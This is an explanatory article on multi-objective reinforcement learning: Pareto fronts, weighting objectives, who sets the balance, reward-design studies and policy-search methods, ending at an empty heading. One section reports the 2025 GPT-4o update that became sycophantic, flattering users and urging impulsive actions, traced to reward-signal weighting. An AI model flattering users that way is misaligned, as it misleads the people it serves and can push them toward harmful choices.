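# Letting practitioners choose the balance between competing objectives in reinforcement learning

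## What a trade-off between objectives is, and when its balance gets fixed

Reinforcement learning is a class of methods for training software to make a series of decisions. The software, called the agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores what just happened. The cycle then repeats from the new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation, and nowadays it is usually a trained neural network. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards.

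That goal requires a single reward, but many tasks have several aims. A medical treatment should work well and have few side effects. A traffic control system should keep delays short and let many vehicles through. When such aims conflict, someone has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate reward for each aim, called an objective, which makes this decision explicit and lets someone other than the programmer make it. Researchers disagree about who should decide and when.

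### The model

The standard model of such a task is the multi-objective Markov decision process, or MOMDP. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the system got there.) Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2022), in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*, write it as a list of six parts:

$$\langle S, A, T, \gamma, \mu, \mathbf{R} \rangle$$

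For a dam, the states $S$ might be the possible water levels in each month, and the actions $A$ the amounts of water the dam can release. The transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action; rain makes it uncertain. $\mu$ gives the probability of each starting state. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. All of this is the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Only the reward function is different:

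$$\mathbf{R}: S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}^d, \quad d \geq 2$$

After each action it returns a list of $d$ numbers, one per objective, in place of a single number.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) models the Nile basin as a MOMDP of realistic size. Each month for 20 simulated years, 240 decisions in all, the agent observes the month and the storage in four reservoirs, then sets the percentage of water to release from each of the four dams. The reward has four entries: Egypt's irrigation deficit, Sudan's irrigation deficit, how reliably the water behind Egypt's High Aswan Dam stays above the minimum level for generating power, and the hydropower from the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam upstream.

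The return of a policy is the reward it collects over time. Because of the rain, and because policies can themselves be random, one normally works with the expected return, which the literature calls the policy's value:

$$\mathbf{G} = \mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\, \mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\, \mathbf{r}_3 + \dots, \qquad \mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_1$ is the reward list that follows the first decision, $\mathbf{r}_2$ the one that follows the second, and so on. $\mathbf{G}$ is the return of a single run, and $\mathbf{V}^{\pi}$ is its average over all the runs that the policy $\pi$ could produce. Each objective has its own sum. If an agent receives (3, 1) and then (1, 4), and $\gamma$ is 0.9, its return is (3 + 0.9, 1 + 3.6), or (3.9, 4.6).

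### Four policies for one reservoir

Suppose a reservoir has a hydropower plant at its dam and farms downstream. Power and irrigation can conflict. *Adaptive (re)operations facilitate environmental flow maintenance downstream of multi-purpose reservoirs* (2024) reports from a study of a real reservoir that supplying more water to meet demand lowers the level behind the dam, so the water falls a shorter distance and generates less electricity. An engineering team has trained four policies for the imagined reservoir, run each through many simulated years, and put the average returns on a scale from 0 to 10.

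| Policy | Power | Irrigation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 10 |

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \;\text{ exactly when }\; V_i^{\pi} \geq V_i^{\pi'} \text{ for every objective } i \text{ and } V_j^{\pi} > V_j^{\pi'} \text{ for at least one objective } j$$

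Anyone who wants power or water would reject a fifth policy scoring (7, 4), because B scores higher on both. None of the four policies in the table dominates another in this way. Power falls and irrigation rises with each step down the table, so in any pair the upper policy is better for power and the lower one is better for irrigation.

Longer simulations would make the scores more accurate, but they still wouldn't rank B against C. B produces 4 more points of power, C delivers 1 more point of irrigation, and facts about the reservoir can't settle whether that 1 point is worth the 4. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) explains that one cannot determine which returns are optimal without additional information about how to prioritise the objectives. This problem doesn't arise with a single objective, because any two scores are either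 equal or one is larger.

The outcomes that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front:

$$\mathcal{F} = \{\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \mid \nexists\, \pi' : \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi}\}$$

All four rows of the table are on it. (Some authors use "Pareto front" for the policies themselves. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) calls the policies the Pareto set and keeps "front" for their returns, which is tidier.)

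Real fronts are longer than four rows, and nobody knows them exactly. If policies can act at random, there are infinitely many policies, so algorithms look for a good approximation of the front. On the Nile model, a specialised water-management method found 327 undominated policies on average. The best of the three reinforcement learning algorithms that Osika and colleagues tested found 41 and, by the usual volume measure, covered 68 per cent as much of the space of outcomes. A person choosing from a front can therefore choose only among the policies the search found, and a better compromise may exist.

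### Turning a list of returns into one number

The missing information about priorities can take the form of a utility function, a rule that turns a list of returns into one number saying how good the outcome is for a given person:

$$u: \mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}$$

A utility function makes any two policies comparable again. The usual minimum assumption is that $u$ is increasing, meaning that more of one objective, with no less of any other, is always better. Hayes and colleagues point out that this is close to what it means for something to be an objective.

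The commonest utility function is a weighted sum. Each objective gets a weight, a non-negative number stating its relative importance, and the weights add up to one:

$$u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i V_i^{\pi}, \qquad w_i \geq 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i = 1$$

In the reservoir example, equal weights of 0.5 give B a utility of 6.5 and the other three options 5 each. B has the highest utility as long as the weight on power is between 5/13 (about 0.38) and 5/7 (about 0.71). Above that range A has the highest utility, and below it D does. No choice of weights makes C the best option, which is one reason to state the balance in some other way.

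The effect of the weights also depends on the units. If the team had scored irrigation from 0 to 100 and left power on its old scale, the same equal weights would select D. So "power and irrigation matter equally" has no definite meaning until someone says how much irrigation counts as one unit.

Often nobody knows the utility function when training starts, only what kind of function it is likely to be. The engineer can then aim for a coverage set: a set of policies that contains a best one for every utility function under consideration. If $\Pi$ is the set of all available policies and $\mathcal{U}$ the set of utility functions someone might turn out to have, a coverage set $CS$ satisfies

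$$\forall u \in \mathcal{U}\;\; \exists \pi \in CS\;\; \forall \pi' \in \Pi : \; u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) \geq u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi'})$$

and every policy in it is best for at least one $u$. For weighted sums A, B and D are enough. For every increasing utility function, the reservoir needs all four. Knowing something about people's preferences in advance thus saves training. Hayes and colleagues give the example of goods that trade on an open market, where utility is simply price times quantity and so a weighted sum, even if nobody yet knows the prices.

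There is a complication about averages. Suppose B's irrigation score of 5 comes from wet years at 10 and equally many dry years at 0. A ministry that looks at totals over decades may be content with that. A fruit grower whose trees die in the first dry year is not, and an average of 5 hides the loss. Formally, one can average first and then apply the utility function, or apply it to each run and then average:

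$$u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]) \quad \text{or} \quad \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})]$$

Maximising the utility of the expected return and maximising the expected utility of the return agree when the utility function is a weighted sum, but they can recommend quite different policies for other utility functions. Hayes and colleagues advise the first where people benefit from many runs of the same policy, and the second where a single run matters, as for a patient who gets one course of treatment.

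### Engineers, decision makers, users and the people affected

Whose utility function is it, though? At least four sorts of people have a claim.

The engineer designs the rewards and trains the agent. The decision maker is the practitioner answerable for how the system is used, such as the reservoir's operator or, in other settings, a clinician or a product manager. The user chooses the running system's settings from day to day, as a controller on the reservoir's night shift or a passenger in a self-driving car might. Affected people, such as the farmers, the households on the power grid and the owners of houses on the shore, never operate the system but live with what it does. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) uses "stakeholders" for both users and affected people.

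In technical papers, "the user" often means whoever's preferences count, which can be the operator, the customer or a whole government. The roles can overlap in practice (a farmer may sit on the water board), but treating them as one obscures who makes a decision and who is affected by it. An engineer who sets a penalty for unmet irrigation demand has made a decision that belongs to the operator, perhaps without noticing, and the operator's own choice affects farmers who may have had no say in it.

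Sometimes there is no single decision maker. Osika and colleagues chose their four objectives to capture the conflicting interests of Ethiopia, Sudan and Egypt. Ethiopia sees its dam as essential to its economic development. Egypt fears for its food and energy supply, and Sudan expects some help against floods but worries about its water. Osika and colleagues describe the negotiations as stalled. A Pareto front can show these governments what they would lose with each concession, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to pick a point on it.

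### When someone fixes the balance

The balance is how much of each objective a policy achieves relative to the others. A person can fix it at broadly three points.

The balance can be fixed before training. Someone specifies the utility function, and the algorithm produces one policy to match. Engineers who work with a single reward do this by default, whether or not they think of it as choosing a balance. Hayes and colleagues describe how this works for a reservoir. Engineers put a large penalty on floods, a positive reward on power and a negative reward on unmet irrigation demand. They then train the agent, look at what it does, and change the numbers if its behaviour is unsatisfactory. Each set of numbers contains a trade-off between preventing floods, generating power and irrigating crops.

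The balance can also be fixed after training, when the algorithm has produced a set of policies and someone selects one. Roijers and colleagues distinguish two versions of this, using the example of a public transport system that has to balance delays against pollution. In the first, pollution credits trade at a price that changes daily, so the planners can compute a set of policies once and use each day's price to determine which is best. In the second, a faster system needs a new railway line that would spoil a beautiful view. Nobody can put a convincing number on the view, so a person or committee compares the alternatives and picks one, and the utility function stays implicit in the choice.

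The balance can also stay adjustable during use. Practitioners can store several policies and switch between them, or train a preference-conditioned policy, a single policy that takes the desired balance as an input and changes its behaviour accordingly. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training method. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws random weights for the objectives and gives them to the network along with the state. It then updates the network according to the return under those weights. After enough episodes, the network should respond suitably to any weights, and a user can change them without retraining, even in the middle of a task. Being able to change the weights is separate from controllability, the paper's term for how far a change in the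 requested balance moves the returns in the intended direction.

These moments can overlap or repeat. An agent can ask a person questions while it is still training, and a choice made after training can lead to new objectives and more training. Hayes and colleagues imagine a traffic controller with low pollution as one of its objectives, where a map of the results shows high pollution around a school. The remedy is to add an objective for places like schools and train again, because no policy in the existing set was trained with the school in mind.

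### What a person can enter

A setting is whatever a person enters to request a balance between the objectives. Settings take several forms, and in the reservoir example these forms lead to different policies.

| Form of setting | Example | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.6 on power, 0.4 on irrigation | B |
| Limit | Irrigation of at least 6, then as much power as possible | C |
| Target outcome | As close as possible to (5, 7) | C |
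| Choice from a list | The operator reads the four rows and picks one | Any |
| Comparisons | "B is better than A"; "B is better than D" | B |

A limit works differently from a weight. As Roijers and colleagues explain, any policy that breaks a limit ranks below any policy that keeps all of them, however well it does on other objectives. If irrigation has to reach 6, B ranks below every policy that meets that limit, despite its 8 points of power. A strict ranking of objectives works similarly. If irrigation comes first and power only breaks ties, D is chosen.

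With comparisons, someone still has to work out a utility function from the answers. If the operator's utility is a weighted sum, preferring B to A puts the weight on power below 5/7, and preferring B to D puts it above 5/13. B is best throughout that range, so asking the operator to compare B and C would have added nothing. In practice, people often compare recordings of behaviour without scores. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such comparisons to learn the reward for each objective, and *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) also accepts "incomparable" as an answer.

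The form a balance takes is mostly independent of when it gets fixed. Weights can be written into a reward function before training or adjusted with a slider afterwards, and a limit can be a design requirement or something a night-shift controller tightens during a drought. The main positions each favour some combination of form and timing. One view is that engineers should fix the balance before training, normally as weights inside a single reward. Another is that decision makers should choose from a list of finished policies after training, mainly because they can then see what they would give up with each option. Supporters of adjustable systems want users to be able to change the balance, usually through weights, while the agent runs. A fourth group cares more about form than timing, and wants people to set limits and priorities instead of weights. The last view is that people should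 only have to judge examples, for instance by comparing them, and that the system should infer the balance from their answers.

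## The view that engineers should fix the balance before training

Engineers who train an agent on a single reward fix the balance between objectives by default. Fixing it can also be a defensible deliberate choice, because the people who understand the agent best set the balance once and everyone else gets a finished, tested system.

### Tuning the weights

At every step, the engineer's reward function multiplies each objective's reward by its weight and adds up the results:

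$$r_t = w_1 r_{1,t} + w_2 r_{2,t}$$

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent on $r_t$. The engineer watches the agent in simulation, adjusts the weights and trains again until the behaviour looks acceptable. (Hayes and colleagues raise five objections to this loop, and use them to argue for keeping the objectives separate.)

A weighted sum is convenient because it gives the same total whether it is applied to each reward or to the accumulated returns, so any single-objective algorithm will work. Other utility functions lack this property. Suppose the operator cares only about the lower of two objectives' scores, and the agent earns (1, 0) in one month and (0, 1) in the next. Ignoring discounting, the total is (1, 1), so the lower score is 1. If the engineer takes the lower score each month and then adds them, the result is 0. As Vamplew and colleagues explain in their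 2024 overview, a non-linear utility function has to apply to the accumulated returns, which complicates the algorithms.

The tuning can go wrong even when training works perfectly. Suppose the reservoir team starts with equal weights and gets policy B, which scores 8 for power and 5 for irrigation. The operator asks for slightly more irrigation, so the team lowers the weight on power a little at a time. Nothing changes until that weight drops from 0.39 to 0.38, when the agent switches to policy D and power falls from 8 to 0. Policy C would have met the request, but no weights produce it.

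Some teams choose their weights more systematically. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes a reward for search agents, which look up information before answering a question. The reward is a score for the answer plus 0.25 times a score for progress in finding the right material, with both scores between 0 and 1. The researchers chose 0.25 so that a fully correct answer would always score higher than a completely wrong one, however good the search. Before training on the combined reward, they also tried several values on 3,840 saved runs to see how often adding the search score would change which of two runs scored higher. Their choice still involves a judgement about what matters, because an answer scoring 0.6 after a perfect search gets 0.85 in total, more than an answer scoring 0.8 with no search progress.

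### Why one might leave it to the engineers

The case for fixing the balance before training is strongest when the utility function is known and won't change. The agent then needs only the policy that is best for that function, and learning others would be wasted work. A network that has to respond to every possible weighting may also do less well on each than one trained for a single weighting.

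A single policy is also easier to test. A water authority that deploys only B can simulate it in floods, droughts and turbine failures, and a regulator can certify the result. If the operator has a slider, someone has to test every position, as well as changes made during a flood. Responsibility is also clearer, since the authority can record who set the weights and who approved them. Operators on the night shift also can't select policy A and leave the farms without water. These are reasonable expectations about how organisations work, but not experimental findings.

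Engineers needn't choose the weights arbitrarily. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues suggest expressing every objective in money, so that an engineer can add them up without weights. Government agencies already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. But someone has to decide whose willingness to pay counts, and Knox and colleagues knew of no work on self-driving cars that had trained an agent on such a measure.

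### Whether a suitable reward exists, and whether anyone can write it

This view assumes that a single number can express what people want from the agent. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known defence of single rewards. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising reward in a rich environment. For example, an agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles might have to learn to recognise pebbles, understand tides and persuade people to help. They discuss conflicting objectives only briefly, writing that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. They treat multi-objective learning as a special case whose solutions don't usually carry over to the general problem.

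The paper by Silver and colleagues gives the engineers less support than its title suggests. Silver and colleagues think that intelligence may emerge from almost any reward, even one for collecting pebbles, but an engineer who has to balance power against irrigation needs one particular behaviour. The engineer depends on an older claim, the reward hypothesis, which says that any goal can be represented by a reward to be maximised. Silver and colleagues mention this hypothesis in a footnote and warn readers not to confuse it with their own. It remains in dispute. *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic* (El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso, 2025) cites theoretical support for it as well as later work with cases where it fails.

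*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is the direct reply to Silver and colleagues ("scalar" means a single number). It points out two limits of a single reward. Weighted sums miss some of the best trade-offs, as they miss policy C, and a strict ranking of objectives can't, in general, be represented as a single number. The importance of the second limit depends on the options. With only the four reservoir policies, a large enough weight on irrigation selects D, as a strict ranking would. The paper also uses generality to argue for lists of rewards, since a single reward is just a list of length one. Methods for lists therefore cover single rewards, but not the reverse.

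Their other argument is more damaging in practice because it doesn't depend on the mathematics of weighted sums. A suitable single reward may exist without anyone being able to write it. Describing a squirrel as maximising "survival", for example, doesn't help anyone build a reward that would make a machine behave like a squirrel. Similarly, suppose policy C for the reservoir always takes the same action in the same situation. A reward of 1 whenever the agent does what C would do, and 0 otherwise, makes C the best policy, so a single reward for C exists. But an engineer can't write that reward without already having C.

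Vamplew and colleagues also question whether engineers are the right people to set the balance. The engineers of a self-driving car are mostly not ethicists or lawyers, they don't own the benefits of its use, and they may not bear the responsibility for deploying it. This weakens the argument from clear responsibility, because the person who set the weights may not be the one who answers for the result. If something goes wrong with an agent trained on a single reward, investigators can learn little more than that its action had the highest expected reward. With separate objectives, they can see what the agent gave up and what it would have done under another trade-off.

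### How well engineers write rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 research papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten of them closely, usually with help from the original researchers. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten papers gave enough detail to calculate the return for each case, and in seven of those nine, the crash scored higher. This can happen when the reward for completing half the journey exceeds the penalty for a collision.

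They then worked out how much risk each reward would tolerate. If $p$ is the probability of a successful trip, driving and staying parked are equally good when

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Suppose a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −90. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected reward at $p = 0.9$, so this reward favours driving even if almost one trip in ten ends in a crash. To bring the tolerated risk down to one trip in a million, the engineer would have to raise the penalty to about 10 million. Setting the penalty at 90 amounts to a decision about acceptable deaths and injuries, though the number may look severe to the engineer who chooses it.

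Even the most cautious of the nine rewards would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. All nine came from research papers, and one was for a racing game, where real-world safety isn't the standard. Small penalties also have a practical use, because a large crash penalty may teach an agent that drives badly at first never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

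All eight of the research teams that described how they designed their rewards had written a weighted sum and adjusted its weights or components by hand until the agent behaved satisfactorily. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found the same habit more widely. Of the 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

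Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design rewards. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied or used reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task was to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Participants wrote a reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

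In 53 per cent of cases the final reward failed to encode the task, meaning that for at least one placement of the food and water, the best policy under that reward did worse at the task than the true best policy. One participant reasoned, plausibly, that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty. But the agent collects 0.3 at every step it spends in that state, so its best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever. Like this participant, 83 per cent judged how good each situation was, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time.

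How well a reward worked also depended on the training method. In a separate computer experiment, Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards with two discount factors, 0.99 and 0.8, and ranked them under each by how well agents performed over the course of training. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Weights that work well in one training set-up may therefore work poorly after a technical change, even if nobody's priorities have changed.

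An hour with a toy problem is very different from an engineering project, and a professional team would have more time to notice an agent that never eats. But the participants' task was easier in one respect, because they knew exactly what counted as success, and thirst mattered only as an obstacle to eating. They had to translate a known aim into a reward, whereas the reservoir's engineers would first have to decide how much irrigation is worth how much power.

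El Mabsout and colleagues take these findings as a reason to change the engineer's tools. They mention a walking robot whose reward combined seven kinds of term, from speed to foot clearance, with carefully balanced weights. In their alternative, the engineer still fixes the balance before training, but states it as logical priorities between objectives. Knox and colleagues point out that people often still have to choose weights after multi-objective training, and that much of their critique applies to that choice too, so handing the weights to someone else wouldn't remove the difficulty.

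### The GPT-4o rollback

Similar problems can arise in a commercial product. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to its language model GPT-4o. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, and that the choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

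The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment, and didn't publish the weights of the reward signals or an experiment that isolated the cause.

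Engineers who tune a reward by watching the results can correct only the faults they notice. OpenAI had followed the usual practice of watching the model's behaviour before release. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company decided to launch.

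The episode also illustrates the advantages that supporters see in this view. OpenAI accepted responsibility for interpreting the feedback correctly, and it had an earlier version to restore, which took about a day. But because there was a single default, one mistake affected a product with 500 million weekly users. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that "a single default can't capture every preference" and promised users more control, including a choice of several default personalities.

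## The view that decision makers should choose from a set of trained policies

Engineers could instead train a range of policies and let someone else pick one, as OpenAI's promise of several personalities suggests. The reservoir team would give the operator all four policies with their scores, rather than only B. The operator could then see what they would give up with each policy before choosing.

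### Five objections to a single fixed reward

Hayes and colleagues argue for this arrangement by criticizing the usual practice of tuning a single reward by hand. They call it "semi-blind" because engineers try a few rewards without examining the whole range. The engineers stop once they find an acceptable policy, which may be far worse than the best one available.

Their evidence comes from two studies of a wet clutch, whose plates run in oil. The agent controls a piston and has to engage the clutch quickly and smoothly. One team used a single discounted reward for both aims and got acceptable results. A later team examined the policies that several different utility functions led to, and some were better than the original ones, so the first team had evidently stopped searching too early. But engineers who kept trying new single rewards might have found the same policies, so the comparison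 supports wider searching more clearly than it supports separate objectives. Searching by hand also uses training time on every discarded reward, which papers rarely report. Hayes and colleagues think that a method designed to produce many policies could need less training time, because it can reuse what it has already learned.

They also object that engineers end up making decisions that belong to others, such as a government. The engineers can't be sure what they are deciding, because they have to guess how changing the reward will change the agent's behaviour. Doubling the reward for power may not double the power output. The reservoir team had this trouble when a slight change in the weights took the agent from B to D. An operator with the table of scores can choose between outcomes without guessing. The engineers still have a good deal of influence, because they decide what to measure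 and which policies to train. The objection is also about who has the right to decide, and experiments are needed to find out whether operators understand the trade-offs.

Another objection, which Vamplew and colleagues also raise, is that a single number hides the reasons for a decision. Suppose a household robot smashes a vase and its owner wants to know why it didn't swerve. With one combined reward, the owner can learn only that swerving would have scored, say, 3.451 lower. With separate objectives, the owner might learn that swerving would have almost eliminated the risk to the vase but raised the probability of hitting the family dog by 0.5 per cent. The robot's predictions need correcting if it overestimated the danger to the dog, but if the estimate was right and the risk was worth taking, the fault lies in the utility function. This is a good reason to keep separate scores, but engineers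 can also do that with one policy, by training it on a weighted sum and recording the expected return for each objective, so the example doesn't show that anyone needs a list of policies.

Hayes and colleagues add that a single reward can't express every kind of preference. Non-linear utility functions cause mathematical trouble, and many people also find it unacceptable to combine moral and economic concerns in one number. Fair outcomes for several people can also be difficult or impossible to express as one reward. However, a list that engineers compile by trying different weights would still leave out policy C, so the objection supports lists of policies only when a more demanding method has produced them.

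Finally, when people change their minds, a team with a stored set of policies can switch to another one instead of retraining. Switching can cause problems, though, as Hayes and colleagues acknowledge in an example about military purchasing. A government that changes its plans pays to wind down one production line and start up another, and its forces may be unbalanced in the meantime. A reservoir operator would face a similar problem. If policy D had drawn the water down to supply the farms, policy A would start with a low reservoir and might produce much less power in its first year than its long-run score suggests. A stored set also doesn't help when the change of mind introduces a new objective, as with the pollution around the school.

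### Compiling the list with weights

The simplest way to produce a set is to train a policy for each of many evenly spaced weights. That wastes effort, because B is the best policy for every weight on power between 0.39 and 0.71. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a more efficient method called optimistic linear support, which uses the policies found so far to decide which weight to try next.

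Let $w$ be the weight on power and $1-w$ the weight on irrigation. The utilities of A, B and D are then

$$u_A = 10w, \qquad u_B = 8w + 5(1-w) = 5 + 3w, \qquad u_D = 10(1-w)$$

The team doesn't know these formulas in advance and learns each one by training a policy. It starts with the extreme weights, training for power alone to get A and for irrigation alone to get D. A and D tie at $w = 0.5$, where $10w = 10(1-w)$ and each has a utility of 5. The team then trains at that weight and gets B, whose utility of 6.5 is higher than 5, so it adds B to the list.

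B now ties with D where $5 + 3w = 10(1-w)$, at $w = 5/13$, and with A where $5 + 3w = 10w$, at $w = 5/7$. Weights where the best policy found so far changes are called corner weights. The team trains at both, finds no better policy, and stops.

| Training run | Weight on power | Best utility already found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | A, with 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | D, with 10 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5 | B, with 6.5 |
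| 4 | 5/13 | 6.15 | No improvement |
| 5 | 5/7 | 7.14 | No improvement |

The method is "optimistic" because it next tries the weight where an undiscovered policy could improve most on the current best. After the third run, the team can't rule out a policy that scores 3 for power and 10 for irrigation. Such a policy would be no better than A, D or B at the weights already tried, but at 5/13 it would beat the current best by 1.15. At 5/7, the most that any undiscovered policy could gain is 0.86, so the team tries 5/13 first. The order hardly matters with two corner weights, but with several objectives and a limited number of runs, it can affect which policies the team finds.

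Stopping after five runs is safe because the largest possible improvement always lies at a corner weight, a theorem that Roijers proved in 2016 and *Demonstration Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates. With two objectives, the best utility found so far forms a straight line between neighbouring corner weights when plotted against $w$. Any other policy's utility is also a straight line, so if it isn't above the first line at either corner weight, it can't be above it anywhere in between.

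Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization*, prove that a search of this kind ends after finitely many steps if the problem has finitely many states and actions and each training run finds an optimal policy. A finite number can still be very large. A dam problem with 12 months, ten water levels and five possible releases has 5<sup>120</sup>, or about 10<sup>84</sup>, policies that always respond to the same situation in the same way. In practice, the method visits far fewer weights than the worst case allows.

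The condition about optimal training is harder to meet. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* combines the search with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action, but acknowledges that this gives no bound on how far the result is from the true coverage set. In the reservoir example, if training at 0.5 had failed to find B, the search would have ended with A and D, and the team would not have known that it had missed the most balanced policy. Engineers still use the approach on large problems. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), for example, applies a deep-learning version of it to generate a set of policies for a power grid.

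### Finding the policies that weights miss

Policy C never appears in this search. Even at 5/13, the weight that suits it best, its utility is 0.92 below that of B and D. Whether this matters depends partly on whether the operator would accept a lottery. Suppose that at the start of each year the operator draws lots and runs B with a probability of 0.8 and D with a probability of 0.2. If one ignores the water carried over from year to year, the averages are

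$$0.8 \times (8, 5) + 0.2 \times (0, 10) = (6.4, 6)$$

That equals C on irrigation and beats it on power, so nobody who cares only about long-run averages would want C. But in about one year out of five, the dam generates no power.

When lotteries are acceptable, the entire front can be computed exactly, at least for problems with finitely many states and actions. In *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove that the achievable returns form a shape with flat faces, that the policies at its corners don't use chance, and that neighbouring corners on the front almost always differ in the action for just one state. Their algorithm therefore starts from one optimal policy and evaluates every policy that differs from it in a single state. It works out which of the surrounding faces belong to the front, moves to the corners of those faces and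 repeats. The dam with 120 states and five releases would have 480 such neighbours to evaluate at each corner, out of 10<sup>84</sup> policies that don't use chance.

Li and colleagues criticise optimistic linear support for finding only the corners of the front. This matters little with two objectives, because straight lines between neighbouring corners complete the front. With three or more objectives, it takes considerable effort to work out which corners belong to the same face.

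Many organisations would refuse a lottery, even one with good average results. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2024) cites safety, accountability and ease of interpretation as reasons to prefer policies that don't act at random, and gives medical treatment protocols as an example. If only such policies are allowed, C can be a sensible choice, so a search has to be able to find it. The paper's method, IPRO, checks whether any policy scores above a given point on every objective, instead of looking for the best policy under a given set of weights.

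IPRO would begin on the reservoir by maximising each objective separately, which gives A and D. Every other undominated policy must then score between 0 and 10 on both objectives. IPRO next looks for a policy that scores above 0 on both and finds B. Policies that B dominates can't be on the front, and no policy dominates B, so IPRO excludes both regions from the search. Any missing policy must now either generate more than 8 points of power or deliver more than 5 points of irrigation. IPRO then looks for a policy with some power and more than 5 points of irrigation, and finds C. Its remaining searches find nothing, and it stops with all four policies.

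IPRO can also say how much it might still be missing. After B, any undiscovered policy on the front lies within 5 points of a known one on each objective, and finding C reduces that distance to 4. The user sets a tolerance $\tau$, and the search ends when the distance is no greater. If $k_j$ is the range of objective $j$ divided by $\tau$ and rounded up, the number of searches is at most

$$\prod_{j=1}^{d} k_j - \prod_{j=1}^{d} (k_j - 1)$$

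With scores from 0 to 10 and a tolerance of 1, this comes to 100 − 81 = 19 searches for two objectives and 3,439 for four, as in the Nile model. The guarantee therefore takes many more searches as objectives are added.

It also depends on a solver that never overlooks a policy. Röpke and colleagues point out that finding a suitable policy of this kind is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. In their experiments they used ordinary deep reinforcement learning as the solver instead. If a later result reveals that the solver made a mistake, IPRO corrects its records, but undetected mistakes stay in the final list.

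The researchers tested IPRO with three learning algorithms on three simulated tasks. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine looks for treasure while saving fuel, and weights can't select some of the best trade-offs. Two versions of IPRO found the complete front in every run, while the two weight-based methods missed policies by average distances of 5.2 and 28.6. Minecart, a mining task, has a front that suits weights, and the weight-based methods did slightly better, with an error of 0.42 against 0.54 for the best version of IPRO. In a robot-arm task with four objectives, one version of IPRO had the smallest error of all the methods, 2.84, but another had an error of 15.02, worse than both weight-based methods. For these measurements, they treated the best policies found by any method as the true front, since nobody knew the real one. IPRO also tended to need more training data, because it learns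 one policy at a time.

### Making a long list usable

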